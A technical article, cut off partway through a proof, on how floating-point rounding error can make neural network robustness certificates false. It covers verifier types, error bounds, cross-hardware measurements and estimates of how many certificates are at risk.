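# How much floating-point unsoundness matters for neural network certificates in practice

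## What does a certificate promise, and where does rounding enter?

A neural network certificate is a claim that the network assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance of a given input. The program that outputs the claim is called a certifier, or verifier. Researchers build certifiers because a change too small for a person to notice can alter an image classifier's answer, and a defence that survives every known attack may fail against a new one. A certificate rules out any such change within the stated distance of one input, because it rests on a proof rather than on the failure of attacks.

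A certificate's proof nearly always assumes exact real arithmetic, but the network runs in floating point, the finite-precision arithmetic of ordinary processors, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The function that runs therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof, so the certificate can be false for the network as it runs. How much this matters depends on the size of the rounding errors and how much margin the certificate leaves for them.

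One example is the small classifier that Murray (2026) studies in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. It is trained on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and labels 98.40% of the test images correctly. For each image it outputs ten scores, called logits, one per digit, and the digit with the largest logit is the predicted class. A margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a competing class, so each image has nine margins. The prediction stays the same as long as all nine are positive.

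The radius, ε, is the distance the certificate covers. Murray uses 0.3 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. One pixel could change by 0.3, or all 784 could change by about 0.011, which is less than three steps on an 8-bit grey scale. The network is robust at an image x if every x' within ε of x gets the same class as x, which means that all nine margins stay positive throughout that ball. A certificate is false if the running network puts some x' in the ball in a different class from x.

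### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier decides every query, at least in exact arithmetic and with enough time. The usual method is mixed-integer programming, optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. It suits networks made of ReLUs, units that output max(z, 0), because these networks are piecewise linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each unit's input z over the ball. If u ≤ 0, the unit always outputs 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. Every other unit gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a) then force its output y to equal max(z, 0). A solver searches the ball for an x' where a competing logit is the larger one. If no such x' exists,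 x is certified. On one MNIST classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and certified the rest.

An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a robust input because it works with an outer approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball and some that it cannot. Bound propagation builds this approximation by enclosing each ReLU between linear functions and carrying the bounds through the layers, which yields a lower bound on the worst margin. Lipschitz-based certification is cruder but needs much less computation. A margin Lipschitz constant L limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, so the margin can fall by at most Lε within the ball, and the input is certified if its margin exceeds Lε. Murray derives L from the spectral norms of the weight matrices.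 A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Combining these worst cases across layers usually overstates the sensitivity of the whole network, but the check still certifies 95.74% of the 10,000 test images in the MNIST example when rounding is ignored.

### What floating point does to a sum

A floating-point number has a fixed count of significant binary digits, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. After each operation the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest floating-point number. The largest relative error from one rounding is called the unit roundoff, u (not the ReLU bound above). It is 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8, in float32 and 2^-53, or about 1.1 × 10^-16, in float64. For results extremely close to zero, a tiny absolute error bound replaces the relative one.

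Errors of that size are harmless in a single operation, but they can make a sum entirely wrong. In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right. Float32 numbers just above 2^24 are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between two of them and is rounded to 2^24, which loses the 1 before the subtraction. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1, so floating-point addition is not associative. The first order gives the wrong answer even though each operation stays within its relative error of 2^-24. The same problem occurs in float64 with larger numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20, which also evaluates to 0.

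Each neuron in the first layer of the MNIST example adds up 784 products. Parallel hardware and different libraries add them in different orders, and nobody specifies the order when they publish the weights.

### Four sources of error

The most obvious place for rounding to enter is the network's execution. Every layer rounds its products and sums, and passes the errors on to the next. Implementations can round differently, so it isn't clear which function "the network" refers to. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) ran the same convolutional networks through five implementations available in PyTorch, some for CPUs and some for GPUs, and found that their numerical errors usually differ. Zombori and colleagues argue that verification should apply to the network as computed in practice, with any order of addition that the machine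 might use. Most verifiers instead analyse an idealised network in exact arithmetic.

The certifier's own arithmetic can also round in the unsafe direction. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact safe radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, point out that evaluating this formula on a computer can give a slightly larger radius, so the certified ball includes a thin shell of inputs beyond the true safe radius. Larger verifiers have more places where such errors can arise. Some merge layers whose ReLUs are always active into one matrix, a computation that the running network never performs. Commercial solvers reorder operations according to proprietary rules. Spectral norms come from iterative methods such as power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can give too small an L even without rounding.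 Exact rational arithmetic removes the certifier's rounding but takes longer. Murray examines a formally verified certifier that works this way, and its certificates can still be false because the network itself still uses rounded arithmetic.

Optimisation solvers deliberately allow for rounding through feasibility tolerances. By default, Gurobi, the solver that Jia and Rinard used, treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is at most 10^-6, and a variable as whole if it is within 10^-5 of a whole number, according to its manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. These tolerances are absolute, whatever the scale of the problem. In the ReLU encoding above, with an upper bound of 10, a switch value of 10^-5 counts as 0 and lets a unit that should be off output as much as 10^-4.

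This does not reliably err on the side of caution, even though a looser constraint admits more candidate counterexamples. The solver does not deliberately search the region of slightly infeasible solutions. Near the edge of that region, the same problem can come out feasible or infeasible depending on the algorithm and on how the solver simplifies the problem beforehand, and an "infeasible" verdict produces a certificate. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* adds that the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that the solution to a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

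Finally, checking whether x' lies in the ball requires computing the norm of the perturbation, the distance between x and x'. If the distance is the largest change in any single pixel, this takes only subtractions and a maximum, and Jia and Rinard note that no error accumulates. Euclidean distance needs a sum of squares and a square root, and both introduce rounding error. Jin and colleagues therefore count their attacks under two threat models. The weak model uses the distance as ordinary floating-point software computes it. The strong model uses an upper bound on the true distance, which cuts the success rate on random linear classifiers from around 50% to around 5%. Only a success under the strong model proves a certificate false, because under the weak model x' may lie slightly outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply. Murray avoids the square root by comparing squared distances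 in exact rational arithmetic.

### When rounding can make a certificate false

We start with the Lipschitz check and a single fixed competing class. Let r(x) be the margin in real arithmetic and f(x) the margin the running network produces. The deviation is the difference between the network's floating-point output and its exact output on the same input. For the margin, the deviation is e(x) = f(x) − r(x), and |e(x)| is at most the sum of the absolute deviations of the two logits.

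The check uses the observed margin and passes if f(x) > Lε. The amount by which it passes is the slack:

s = f(x) − Lε

The check allows for a fall of Lε in the margin. Between x and some particular x' in the ball, the real margin falls by only r(x) − r(x'). The difference is the conservatism of the check at x':

c = Lε − (r(x) − r(x'))

If L is a valid constant, c is never negative. It is smallest at the x' where the real margin falls furthest, and that smallest value is the conservatism for the ball as a whole. Rearranging the two definitions gives r(x') = s + c − e(x), and adding the deviation at x' gives the margin that the running network produces there:

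f(x') = s + c − e(x) + e(x')

For the competing class to win at x', this has to be zero or less. So the certificate can be false only if

e(x) − e(x') ≥ s + c

which means that the deviations at the certified input and at the refuting input, taken together, must reach slack plus conservatism. Murray states the same condition in words. With several competing classes, it must hold for at least one of them.

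Suppose, for illustration, that L is 5, the radius is 0.3 and the observed margin is 1.9. The check allows for a fall of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so the slack is 0.4. If the real margin never falls by more than 0.9 within the ball, the conservatism is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. The two deviations must then add up to at least 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 logit before any x' can refute the certificate.

The deviation at x matters because the observed margin may be larger than the exact one, which might not have passed the check. The deviation at x' matters because the floating-point network may cross the decision boundary where the exact network stays just short of it. A larger L cannot account for both deviations. Rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, and for any L, Lε is less than the shift when the radius ε is small enough.

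The condition is different for verifiers that bound the worst margin directly, such as mixed-integer programming and bound propagation. They compute a lower bound B on the real margin over the whole ball, without starting from f(x), and certify x if B is positive. The slack s is then B, the conservatism c at x' is r(x') − B, and the running network's margin at x' is s + c + e(x'). The deviation at x no longer appears, so the certificate can be false only if the deviation at the refuting input alone reaches s + c, which equals the real margin at x'. (If the running network already puts x in another class, x is its own refuting input.) For a complete verifier, B equals the worst real margin, so at the worst point there is no conservatism and the slack must absorb the whole deviation. An input with a worst margin of 10^-7 logits gets the same certificate as an input with a worst margin of 10.

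All of this assumes that L and B are correct. If rounding in the certifier or a solver tolerance makes the bound too favourable by q logits, the reported slack is too large by q, and the deviations need only reach s + c − q. If q is at least s + c, the certificate can be false even for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. Similarly, if an error in the norm admits an x' that lies a distance d outside the ball, the required deviation falls by up to L·d, although such an x' does not strictly refute the certificate.

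Someone trying to cause a failure can choose the input, the radius, the weights and the deployment environment. The input can be one with almost no slack; Jia and Rinard dimmed test images until the verifier's verdict was about to change. Raising the radius until Lε nearly equals the margin also uses up the slack. For an input close to the decision boundary, shrinking the radius reduces the conservatism, which cannot exceed Lε for the ball as a whole. The weights can enlarge the deviations without changing L, for example through huge biases that cancel in real arithmetic. The deployment environment, meaning the number format, summation order, libraries and hardware, can change the deviations after certification.

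## How large is the rounding error in a network's output?

Rounding can make a certificate false only if the deviations reach slack plus conservatism. Error analysis bounds these deviations for every input and summation order, and a proof has to use that bound. The errors measured when networks are run are usually far smaller, and they are a better guide to what an ordinary user will encounter.

### The worst case for one neuron

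Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products. A neuron multiplies each of its n inputs x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the products. Each rounded operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. A product picks up one such factor when the processor computes it, and one more at every addition it passes through afterwards. The sum takes n − 1 additions, so no product picks up more than n factors, whatever order the machine adds in. The computed sum is therefore

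w_1·x_1·(1 + θ_1) + … + w_n·x_n·(1 + θ_n)

where every θ_j is at most γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1 in size. The error of the whole sum is at most

γ_n · (|w_1·x_1| + … + |w_n·x_n|)

Murray uses γ_n in this form. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) uses the slightly larger nu/(1 − nu). Both are about n times u when that product is small. In float32, the product is 4.7 × 10^-5 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 1.8 × 10^-4 for the 3,072 values of a colour image from CIFAR-10, another standard test set.

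The factor γ_n multiplies the sum of the absolute products, which can be much larger than the result. Suppose the 784 absolute products add up to 20, but positive and negative products nearly cancel and the neuron's true value is 0.5. The error can then be as large as 20 × 4.7 × 10^-5, or about 0.0009, which is 0.19% of the result. The ratio of the two sums, here 40, is the condition number of the dot product. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) shows that each neuron's relative error is proportional to this ratio times the condition number of the activation function. The ratio can vary widely between neurons in the same layer, so the paper's method computes a layer in low precision, estimates the ratios from the result, and recomputes only the neurons with large ratios in higher precision. On small MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks,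 this often gave a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than using one precision for all neurons.

### When rounding errors partly cancel

The error reaches the bound given by γ_n only if all n rounding errors are as large as possible and have the same sign. If their signs are roughly random, the total grows with the square root of n, as in a random walk. For 784 products in float32, this gives a factor of about 28u, or 1.7 × 10^-6, in place of γ_n.

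| Products in the sum | float32, worst case | float32, partly cancelling | float64, worst case | float64, partly cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 4.7 × 10^-5 | 1.7 × 10^-6 | 8.7 × 10^-14 | 3.1 × 10^-15 |
| 3,072 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-6 | 3.4 × 10^-13 | 6.2 × 10^-15 |

If each rounding error averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were, the factor stays below roughly λ√n·u with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2), for any positive λ. Beuzeville and colleagues set λ to 1 in their experiments, where the formula gives a negative probability and so guarantees nothing. Their curves are therefore best read as estimates of typical error. With λ = 4, the probability is 99.93% and the factor for 784 products is 6.7 × 10^-6. With λ = 7.5, the bound fails at most about once in 10^12 executions, and the factor is still only 1.3 × 10^-5. That is roughly a quarter of the worst case, so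 trying inputs at random is a poor way to find the worst case.

This argument depends on the assumption about averages, which holds for stochastic rounding, where the machine rounds each result up or down at random, with weighted probabilities. Ordinary processors round to the nearest representable number, so the errors are fixed for a given input and summation order, and for some inputs they could add up instead of cancelling. A certificate covers every input in the ball, so it can't rely on this argument.

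Errors should also be small in trained networks whose weights average about zero. Positive and negative products then offset each other throughout the sum, which keeps the running total small, and each addition's rounding error is proportional to that total. Beuzeville and colleagues apply an earlier result for such data, in which the factor no longer depends on n, and estimate the factor at about 2.5u, or 1.5 × 10^-7 in float32. This is again relative to the sum of absolute products, so a neuron whose true value is very near zero can still have a large relative error, although its absolute error is small.

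Sometimes there is no rounding error. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a specification, without training. Many of these weights are small integers or short binary fractions such as 3/8. If the absolute values of a neuron's weight-input products and bias add up to at most 2^24, counted in units of the finest binary fraction involved, float32 can hold every partial sum exactly and the order of addition makes no difference. Trained weights generally use all 24 binary digits, so this rarely helps with the networks people certify.

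### How the error passes through the layers

The first layer's input is already a floating-point vector, so it has no rounding error. Later layers receive slightly wrong inputs and add their own errors. Murray bounds the accumulated error with a recursion, which we can derive in a few steps if we leave out the biases at first.

Let z be the exact output of the previous layer and ẑ the computed one, so that d = ẑ − z is the deviation so far. The current layer has the weight matrix W. By the dot-product bound, the machine computes (W + ΔW)ẑ, where each entry of ΔW is at most γ_n times the size of the corresponding weight. Exact arithmetic would give Wz. The difference is

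(W + ΔW)ẑ − Wz = Wd + ΔWẑ

Here Wd is the old deviation after passing through the weights, and ΔWẑ is the rounding error that this layer adds.

Now take lengths. W can lengthen d by at most its spectral norm, ‖W‖. ΔW can lengthen ẑ by at most γ_n‖|W|‖, where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. Let D be a bound on the length of d and r a bound on the length of z, so that ẑ is at most r + D long. The ReLU that follows never moves two numbers further apart and does no rounding. The deviation after the layer is therefore at most

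D_new = (‖W‖ + γ_n‖|W|‖) · D + γ_n‖|W|‖ · r

The bracket is the amplification factor, and the last term is the fresh error. D starts at 0. To cover the whole ball, r starts at the length of the input plus the radius, and each layer multiplies it by ‖W‖. Biases add their own length to r and one more rounding per neuron. Some software replaces results too small for normal floating-point numbers with zero, but this hardly matters in float32 because the resulting error is less than 2^-126 (around 10^-38) per operation.

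A certificate depends on the margin between two logits. Error from earlier layers affects this margin through the difference of the two logits' weight rows, w_i − w_j. The rounding error added when computing the logits depends on the larger vector |w_i| + |w_j|, because the machine rounds the two dot products separately and their errors may not cancel.

Here is the recursion on a two-layer network with invented numbers. The input has 784 pixels and length 9. The radius is 0.3, so r starts at 9 + 0.3 = 9.3. The hidden layer has 100 neurons, no biases, ‖W‖ = 1.5 and ‖|W|‖ = 8. For the two output rows, w_i − w_j has length 1.2 and |w_i| + |w_j| has length 1.6.

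- Hidden layer: the old deviation is zero, so only the fresh error counts. It is 4.67 × 10^-5 × 8 × 9.3, or about 0.0035. The bound r rises to 1.5 × 9.3 = 13.95.
- Output: the amplified old deviation is 1.2 × 0.0035, or about 0.0042. The fresh error, from sums of only 100 products, is 5.96 × 10^-6 × 1.6 × 13.95, or about 0.00013.

The margin deviates by at most 0.0043 logits, and nearly all of that comes from the wide first layer. The correction γ_n‖|W|‖ inside the amplification factor is too small to change this figure. In float64 the same calculation gives 8 × 10^-12. If we replace n by √n in both layers, as a rough guess at typical rounding, the float32 figure drops to 0.00016. This is probably still too high for a real network, because it keeps the worst-case values for everything except the rounding errors.

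Those values compound because the recursion allows for a deviation that points in the direction each matrix stretches most, and for activations that grow by the full spectral norm at each layer. With eight layers of norm 1.5, it multiplies the first layer's error by 1.5^7, or about 17. Murray notes that the bound on the activations typically grows far beyond their real size, and tightens it with measurements from a float64 run. For a single input, the distance between the float32 result and the result of that float64 run, plus the negligible worst-case bound for float64, is a rigorous bound on the float32 deviation. This bound doesn't cover the other inputs in the ball, because their rounding errors are different.

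Bhattacharjee and colleagues track the error in each neuron separately instead of the length of the whole error vector. Their recursion uses the actual activations for a given input, which helps, but it propagates earlier errors through |W| instead of W. In the invented network, that could amplify errors by a factor of up to 8, where the spectral norm allows only 1.5, so I expect the bound to become loose quickly in deep networks with weights of mixed sign. It works well on small networks. One of their networks recognizes Roman numerals using weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form, and its outputs clear the decision threshold by 57 times the bound.

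Beuzeville and colleagues ask how much the weights and input would have to change for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic to produce the computed output. The smallest such relative change is the backward error. For a layer with n inputs, the bound is again about nu, plus a term for the activation function, so with 784 inputs the required change is around the fifth significant digit of each weight. Rounding seriously affects the network's output only if the output is sensitive to changes that small. The condition number measures this sensitivity, and multiplying it by the backward error bounds the forward error, which is the relative error of the output.

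### What measurements show

To test these bounds, Beuzeville and colleagues trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Throughout training, they compared float32 outputs with float64 outputs on ten test images. The √n bound tracked the errors but was rather pessimistic. The bound that assumes zero-mean weights was much closer. A convolutional network had a backward error about ten times lower than the fully connected one, but its forward error was of the same order because its condition number was about ten times higher. Ten images and two networks are a small sample, but the networks are not contrived, since both reached about 90% accuracy through ordinary training.

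Jia and Rinard looked at a much finer scale. They took an image that a verifier had certified, changed the pixel with the largest gradient by amounts between −10^-6 and 10^-6, and plotted the largest change in any logit. No ReLU switched on or off in this range, so in exact arithmetic each logit would have changed linearly with the pixel. The measured change fluctuated irregularly, sometimes by a large amount after a tiny step in the pixel, which can only be rounding error. A deviation measured at one input is therefore a poor guide to the exact deviation at neighbouring inputs, although the general size may be similar.

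Jia and Rinard found that the outputs of PyTorch's convolution implementations on the MNIST test set already differ after the first layer, a single linear operation. When they searched for the worst margin, they allowed for numerical error in the verifier itself with an experimentally chosen tolerance of 3 × 10^-6 logits on either side.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran fixed image classifiers on 75 hardware platforms. For a single model and input, they got up to 26 different vectors of class probabilities. The 64 CPU platforms produced between 3 and 16 different results, depending on the model, but each CPU gave the same result on every run. On GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same machine. TensorFlow, the software they used, times several convolution algorithms before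 the first run and picks the fastest for each layer, so its choice can change with the load on the machine. On one GPU, 33 runs of the same model on the same data used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs.

Predicted classes rarely changed, because most of these differences are tiny. In their conference slides, Schlögl and colleagues show one image that two Intel processors classify as a shirt with confidence 0.98742348, while an AMD processor gives 0.98742346. A second image lies almost exactly between two classes. The Intel processors classify it as a shirt with confidence 0.50000011, and the AMD processor classifies it as a coat with confidence 0.49999996. These probabilities imply that the margin between shirt and coat differs by at least about 4 × 10^-7 logits between the machines. This difference changes the predicted class only because the margin was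 already that small.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the largest networks in this group of studies. Their system, *TAO*, checks that a remote provider really ran the model it promised, so they had to measure how far honest runs can differ. They ran the language models BERT-large and Qwen3-8B and the image classifier ResNet-152 in float32 on four types of Nvidia GPU, and compared the output of every operator (a single step such as a matrix multiplication). Typical discrepancies were between 10^-6 and 10^-5 and stayed roughly constant from the first layers to the last, with a few local spikes.

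Yao and colleagues also calculated a theoretical bound for each operator. The bound covers only the operator's own rounding, whereas the discrepancies come from complete runs and so include errors passed on from earlier operators. For the two language models, the bounds were still 100 to 1,000 times larger than the discrepancies. For ResNet-152, the two were about the same size, except that the bounds had a longer tail of large values. The wide margin found for the language models therefore does not apply to every network.

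Small errors at thousands of operators could in principle add up. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who can add an error to every operator's output and uses gradients to choose errors that shrink the margin. One set of attacks limited the errors to the range observed between GPUs, and another allowed any error within the deterministic worst-case bounds. The last two columns of the table give the average drop in the margin, in logits, over the attacks that failed to change the prediction.

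| Model | Typical discrepancy per operator | Theoretical bound per operator | Margin shift, observed range | Margin shift, worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | up to 10^-6 | about 10^-3 | 0.02 | 8.3–8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 0.8–0.9 | 19–21 |
| ResNet-152 | about 10^-5 | about 10^-5 | 0.3 | 2.5–2.7 |

Real rounding errors don't line up like this, so honest runs should differ by much less than even the fourth column. The figures show how much of the worst case comes from errors lining up. For Qwen3-8B, errors of the size GPUs produce could move a margin by most of a logit if someone could choose all of them at once.

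The difference between two machines' outputs does not directly measure how far either deviates from exact arithmetic. Two GPUs that add in the same order can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If their results differ, we can conclude only that at least one deviates from the exact result by half the difference or more. *Numerical Stability of DeepGOPlus Inference* (2022) describes a complementary test, in which random noise was injected into the floating-point operations of a network that predicts protein functions. The resulting noise in the output had the same magnitude, so the network did not amplify it.

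Direct measurements in float64 are scarcer because researchers normally treat float64 results as exact. Murray's search for false certificates at extremely small radii provides an indirect measurement. It succeeds at radii from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 in float32, and from 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 in float64. The float32 radii are about 4 × 10^8 times larger, close to the ratio of the two unit roundoffs, 5.4 × 10^8. Rounding error in these networks therefore seems to be almost exactly proportional to the unit roundoff.

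### What makes the error larger

The worst-case bound grows with network width, because a neuron with more inputs adds up more products. Murray trained networks with five hidden layers on HIGGS, a particle-physics data set, and varied only the number of neurons per layer. Going from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the share of certificates lost to the worst-case bound from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Convolutions have a smaller bound because each output depends only on the inputs under its filter. A 5 × 5 filter on a single-channel image adds up 25 products, which gives a worst-case factor of 1.5 × 10^-6.

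Measured differences also grow with the amount of arithmetic. Schlögl and colleagues ran single convolution layers with 10^3 to 10^8 multiplications and counted how many leading binary digits agreed across platforms in the worst element of each output. The count fell steadily to zero, which they interpret as a difference of at least a factor of two. I doubt that a count of zero always means this. Under their definition, the count is also zero for two nearly equal numbers on either side of a power of two, such as 1 and 0.9999999, and a layer with millions of outputs is likely to contain such a pair.

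Depth matters mainly because each layer can amplify the errors from earlier layers. If each layer has a spectral norm near 1, earlier errors pass through at about the same size, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. If the norms are all near 2, ten layers can multiply an early error by about a thousand. The flat error profiles in TAO suggest that real deep networks behave more like the first case, or better.

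Rounding is most dangerous when large intermediate values later cancel, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. If one layer adds a million to a value of about 1 and the next layer subtracts it, the float32 result can be wrong by about 0.03. Murray deliberately caused such cancellation with huge biases in a network's last hidden layer, and the deviation grew about a millionfold.

Winograd convolution enlarges rounding errors. It transforms the input and the filter so that the convolution needs fewer multiplications, then transforms the result back. This is faster, but it rounds at several stages, and Jia and Rinard report that it has higher numerical error than the other implementations they tried. The analysis above does not cover it, because the machine no longer computes the dot product that γ_n describes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude it from their float32 guarantees for this reason. They also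 exclude convolutions based on Fourier transforms and matrix units that silently use a shorter format. A user may not know which algorithm ran, because the software can choose a different one for each layer.

Trained networks usually avoid the worst of these features. Common training methods start with small, zero-mean weights, scaled to the width of the layer so that activations stay a similar size across layers. Beuzeville and colleagues note that the weights of well-known trained image models, including ResNet-50, still roughly follow a zero-mean normal distribution. Training for Lipschitz certification also directly encourages low sensitivity, which limits the amplification of rounding errors. Training itself runs in floating point, so weights that produced large rounding errors would also produce noisy losses and gradients, and gradient descent is unlikely to settle on them by accident.

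None of this guarantees that a network's rounding error is small. Test accuracy would not reveal a large error either, because Murray's network with the huge biases still labels 98.33% of the test images correctly, almost as many as the original. Running the same images in float32 and float64 and comparing the logits would reveal it at once.

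## How much room do certificates leave for rounding error?

Float32 rounding typically moves the margin of an ordinary trained network by between 10^-7 and 10^-5 logits. An error of that size can make a certificate false only if the input passed the certifier's check by a similarly small amount. The risk therefore depends on how many certified inputs passed that narrowly.

Margins and rounding errors can be compared only within one network, because logits have no fixed unit. Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by 1,024 multiplies every margin, Lipschitz constant and rounding error by 1,024 and leaves the certificates unchanged. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a toy network whose two weights are so small that the margin can change by at most about 7 × 10^-12 logits per unit of distance. An error of 10^-5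 logits would be larger than any margin this network produces on ordinary inputs, but the network's own rounding errors are correspondingly tiny.

### What is known about slack

Very few papers publish a distribution of slack. Most report only the share of test inputs that pass at one or more standard radii. Some compute related quantities for other purposes. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) bounds the worst margins of CIFAR-10 images to compare the speed and accuracy of bounding algorithms. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots margin histograms for MNIST and CIFAR models at different stages of training. Neither reports how narrowly inputs passed a certifier's check.

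Certified accuracy at several radii is a coarse substitute. If a network's logit vector has Lipschitz constant L, the margin between two logits can fall by at most √2·L per unit of Euclidean distance. The certifier therefore passes an input at radius ε if its margin exceeds √2·L·ε. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write certified accuracy as the share of test inputs whose margin for the correct class exceeds this threshold. The difference between the certified accuracies at two radii is the share of inputs with margins between the two thresholds.

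*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists such figures for several CIFAR-10 networks. One of them, AOL, has an L of at most 1 by construction and labels 71.6% of the test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Each step of 36/255 raises the threshold by 0.2 logits, and the three steps from radius 0 lower accuracy by 7.6, 7.6 and 7.4 percentage points. A second network, SLL, loses 8.5, 9.1 and 8.6 points over the same steps, so at this resolution the margins are spread almost evenly. At the smallest radius, about 760 of AOL's 10,000 test images are certified with less than 0.2 logits of slack.

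For complete verifiers, the nearest equivalent is each input's exact robust radius, the largest radius at which the verifier still certifies it. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) searched for this radius on about 100 training and 100 test images for each of 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, where the radius limits how much each pixel can change. For 11 of the networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of the radii, which has a long tail of large values. One network was robust on 93% of its correctly classified training images at a radius of 0.012 and on 66% at 0.04, so on average about 1% of those images have a robust radius in each interval of 0.001 between the two.

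To convert this to logits, we need to know how fast the worst margin falls as the ball grows. Suppose, for illustration, that an image starts with a margin of 4 logits and loses all of it at a radius of 0.04, a rate of 100 logits per unit of radius. At that rate, an error of 10^-5 logits matters only for images whose robust radius exceeds the certified radius by less than 10^-7. At a density of 1% of images per 0.001 of radius, that is one image in a million.

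Both calculations extrapolate a long way. The AOL figures describe bands 0.2 logits wide. Bosman and colleagues tested radii 0.002 apart, which is also 0.2 logits at the assumed rate. A cluster of inputs within 10^-5 logits of failing would not show up in either data set.

Data on conservatism, the other source of room for rounding error, are also scattered. *Certified Training* (2022) compares interval bounds, the simplest form of bound propagation, with exact worst margins on 100 test images and finds the interval bounds relatively loose. Interval bounds can be much tighter on networks trained to do well under them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports a verified error of 2.92% from interval bounds on an MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, against 2.23% from exact verification, so only 0.69% of the test images were robust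 but failed the interval check. Networks trained against their own certifier's bound may therefore have little conservatism to absorb rounding error.

### How many certificates are at risk?

An invented example shows the order of magnitude. Suppose that a certifier passes 10,000 inputs at a standard radius, that 1% of them have slack below 0.1 logits, and that those 100 inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. An error of 10^-5 logits covers one ten-thousandth of that range. The expected number of certificates with slack smaller than the error is

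100 × (10^-5 / 0.1) = 0.01

About one such test set in a hundred would contain an endangered certificate. The number of endangered certificates is proportional to the error, so an error of 10^-3 logits would endanger one per test set and an error of 10^-2 would endanger ten. At AOL's measured density of 760 images per 0.2 logits, rather than the invented density, an error of 10^-5 would endanger 0.04 certificates per test set.

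The estimate counts a certificate as at risk whenever the slack is smaller than the error. This assumes that the ball always contains a point where the margin falls by the full amount the check allows. That is rarely true with a Lipschitz certifier, because its bound is conservative, so the real number of false certificates should be lower than the estimate. A complete verifier has no such conservatism, so there is no reason to lower the estimate for it.

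The estimate also assumes a fixed error of 10^-5 that always reduces the margin. Rounding errors can also increase the margin, so this assumption makes the estimate too high. But a ball contains an enormous number of floating-point inputs, and the certificate is false if even one of them crosses the boundary. The relevant error is therefore the largest among the inputs close to the boundary, which may be several times larger than a typical measured error.

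The assumption of an even spread is the hardest to check. Brau and colleagues describe a common loss function, the hinge loss, that penalises a training example only while its margin is below √2·L·ε, so training for certification could crowd inputs just above the threshold. The crowding would have to be very dense to change the conclusion, though. For an error of 10^-5 to endanger one certificate in expectation, a tenth of the 10,000 inputs would need to lie within 0.01 logits of the threshold.

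Researchers often train at a slightly larger radius than they certify, which moves any such cluster of examples away from the threshold. Murray trained two of the networks discussed below at a radius of 0.4 and certified them at 0.3. An example that barely meets the training target then has a slack of 0.1 times the margin's Lipschitz constant.

The estimate fails if the radius depends on the input. Some certifiers output the largest radius they can certify for each input instead of testing a standard radius. For a Lipschitz certifier, this radius is the margin divided by √2·L. Every certificate then has essentially zero slack, so only conservatism can keep it true despite rounding error.

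### A check that allows for rounding

Murray replaces this guesswork with a proof for each input. The method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and adds two error bounds. E_ctr limits how far rounding can move the margin at the certified input x, the centre of the ball, and E_ball limits how far it can move the margin at any input in the ball. Both come from the layer-by-layer recursion in the previous section, run with a radius of zero for E_ctr and the full radius for E_ball.

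Take any x' in the ball, with f again the running network's margin and r the exact one. The proof has three steps:

- Rounding at x' costs at most E_ball, so f(x') ≥ r(x') − E_ball.
- Moving from x to x' costs at most Lε in real arithmetic, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the margin, so r(x') ≥ r(x) − Lε.
- Rounding at x costs at most E_ctr, so r(x) ≥ f(x) − E_ctr.

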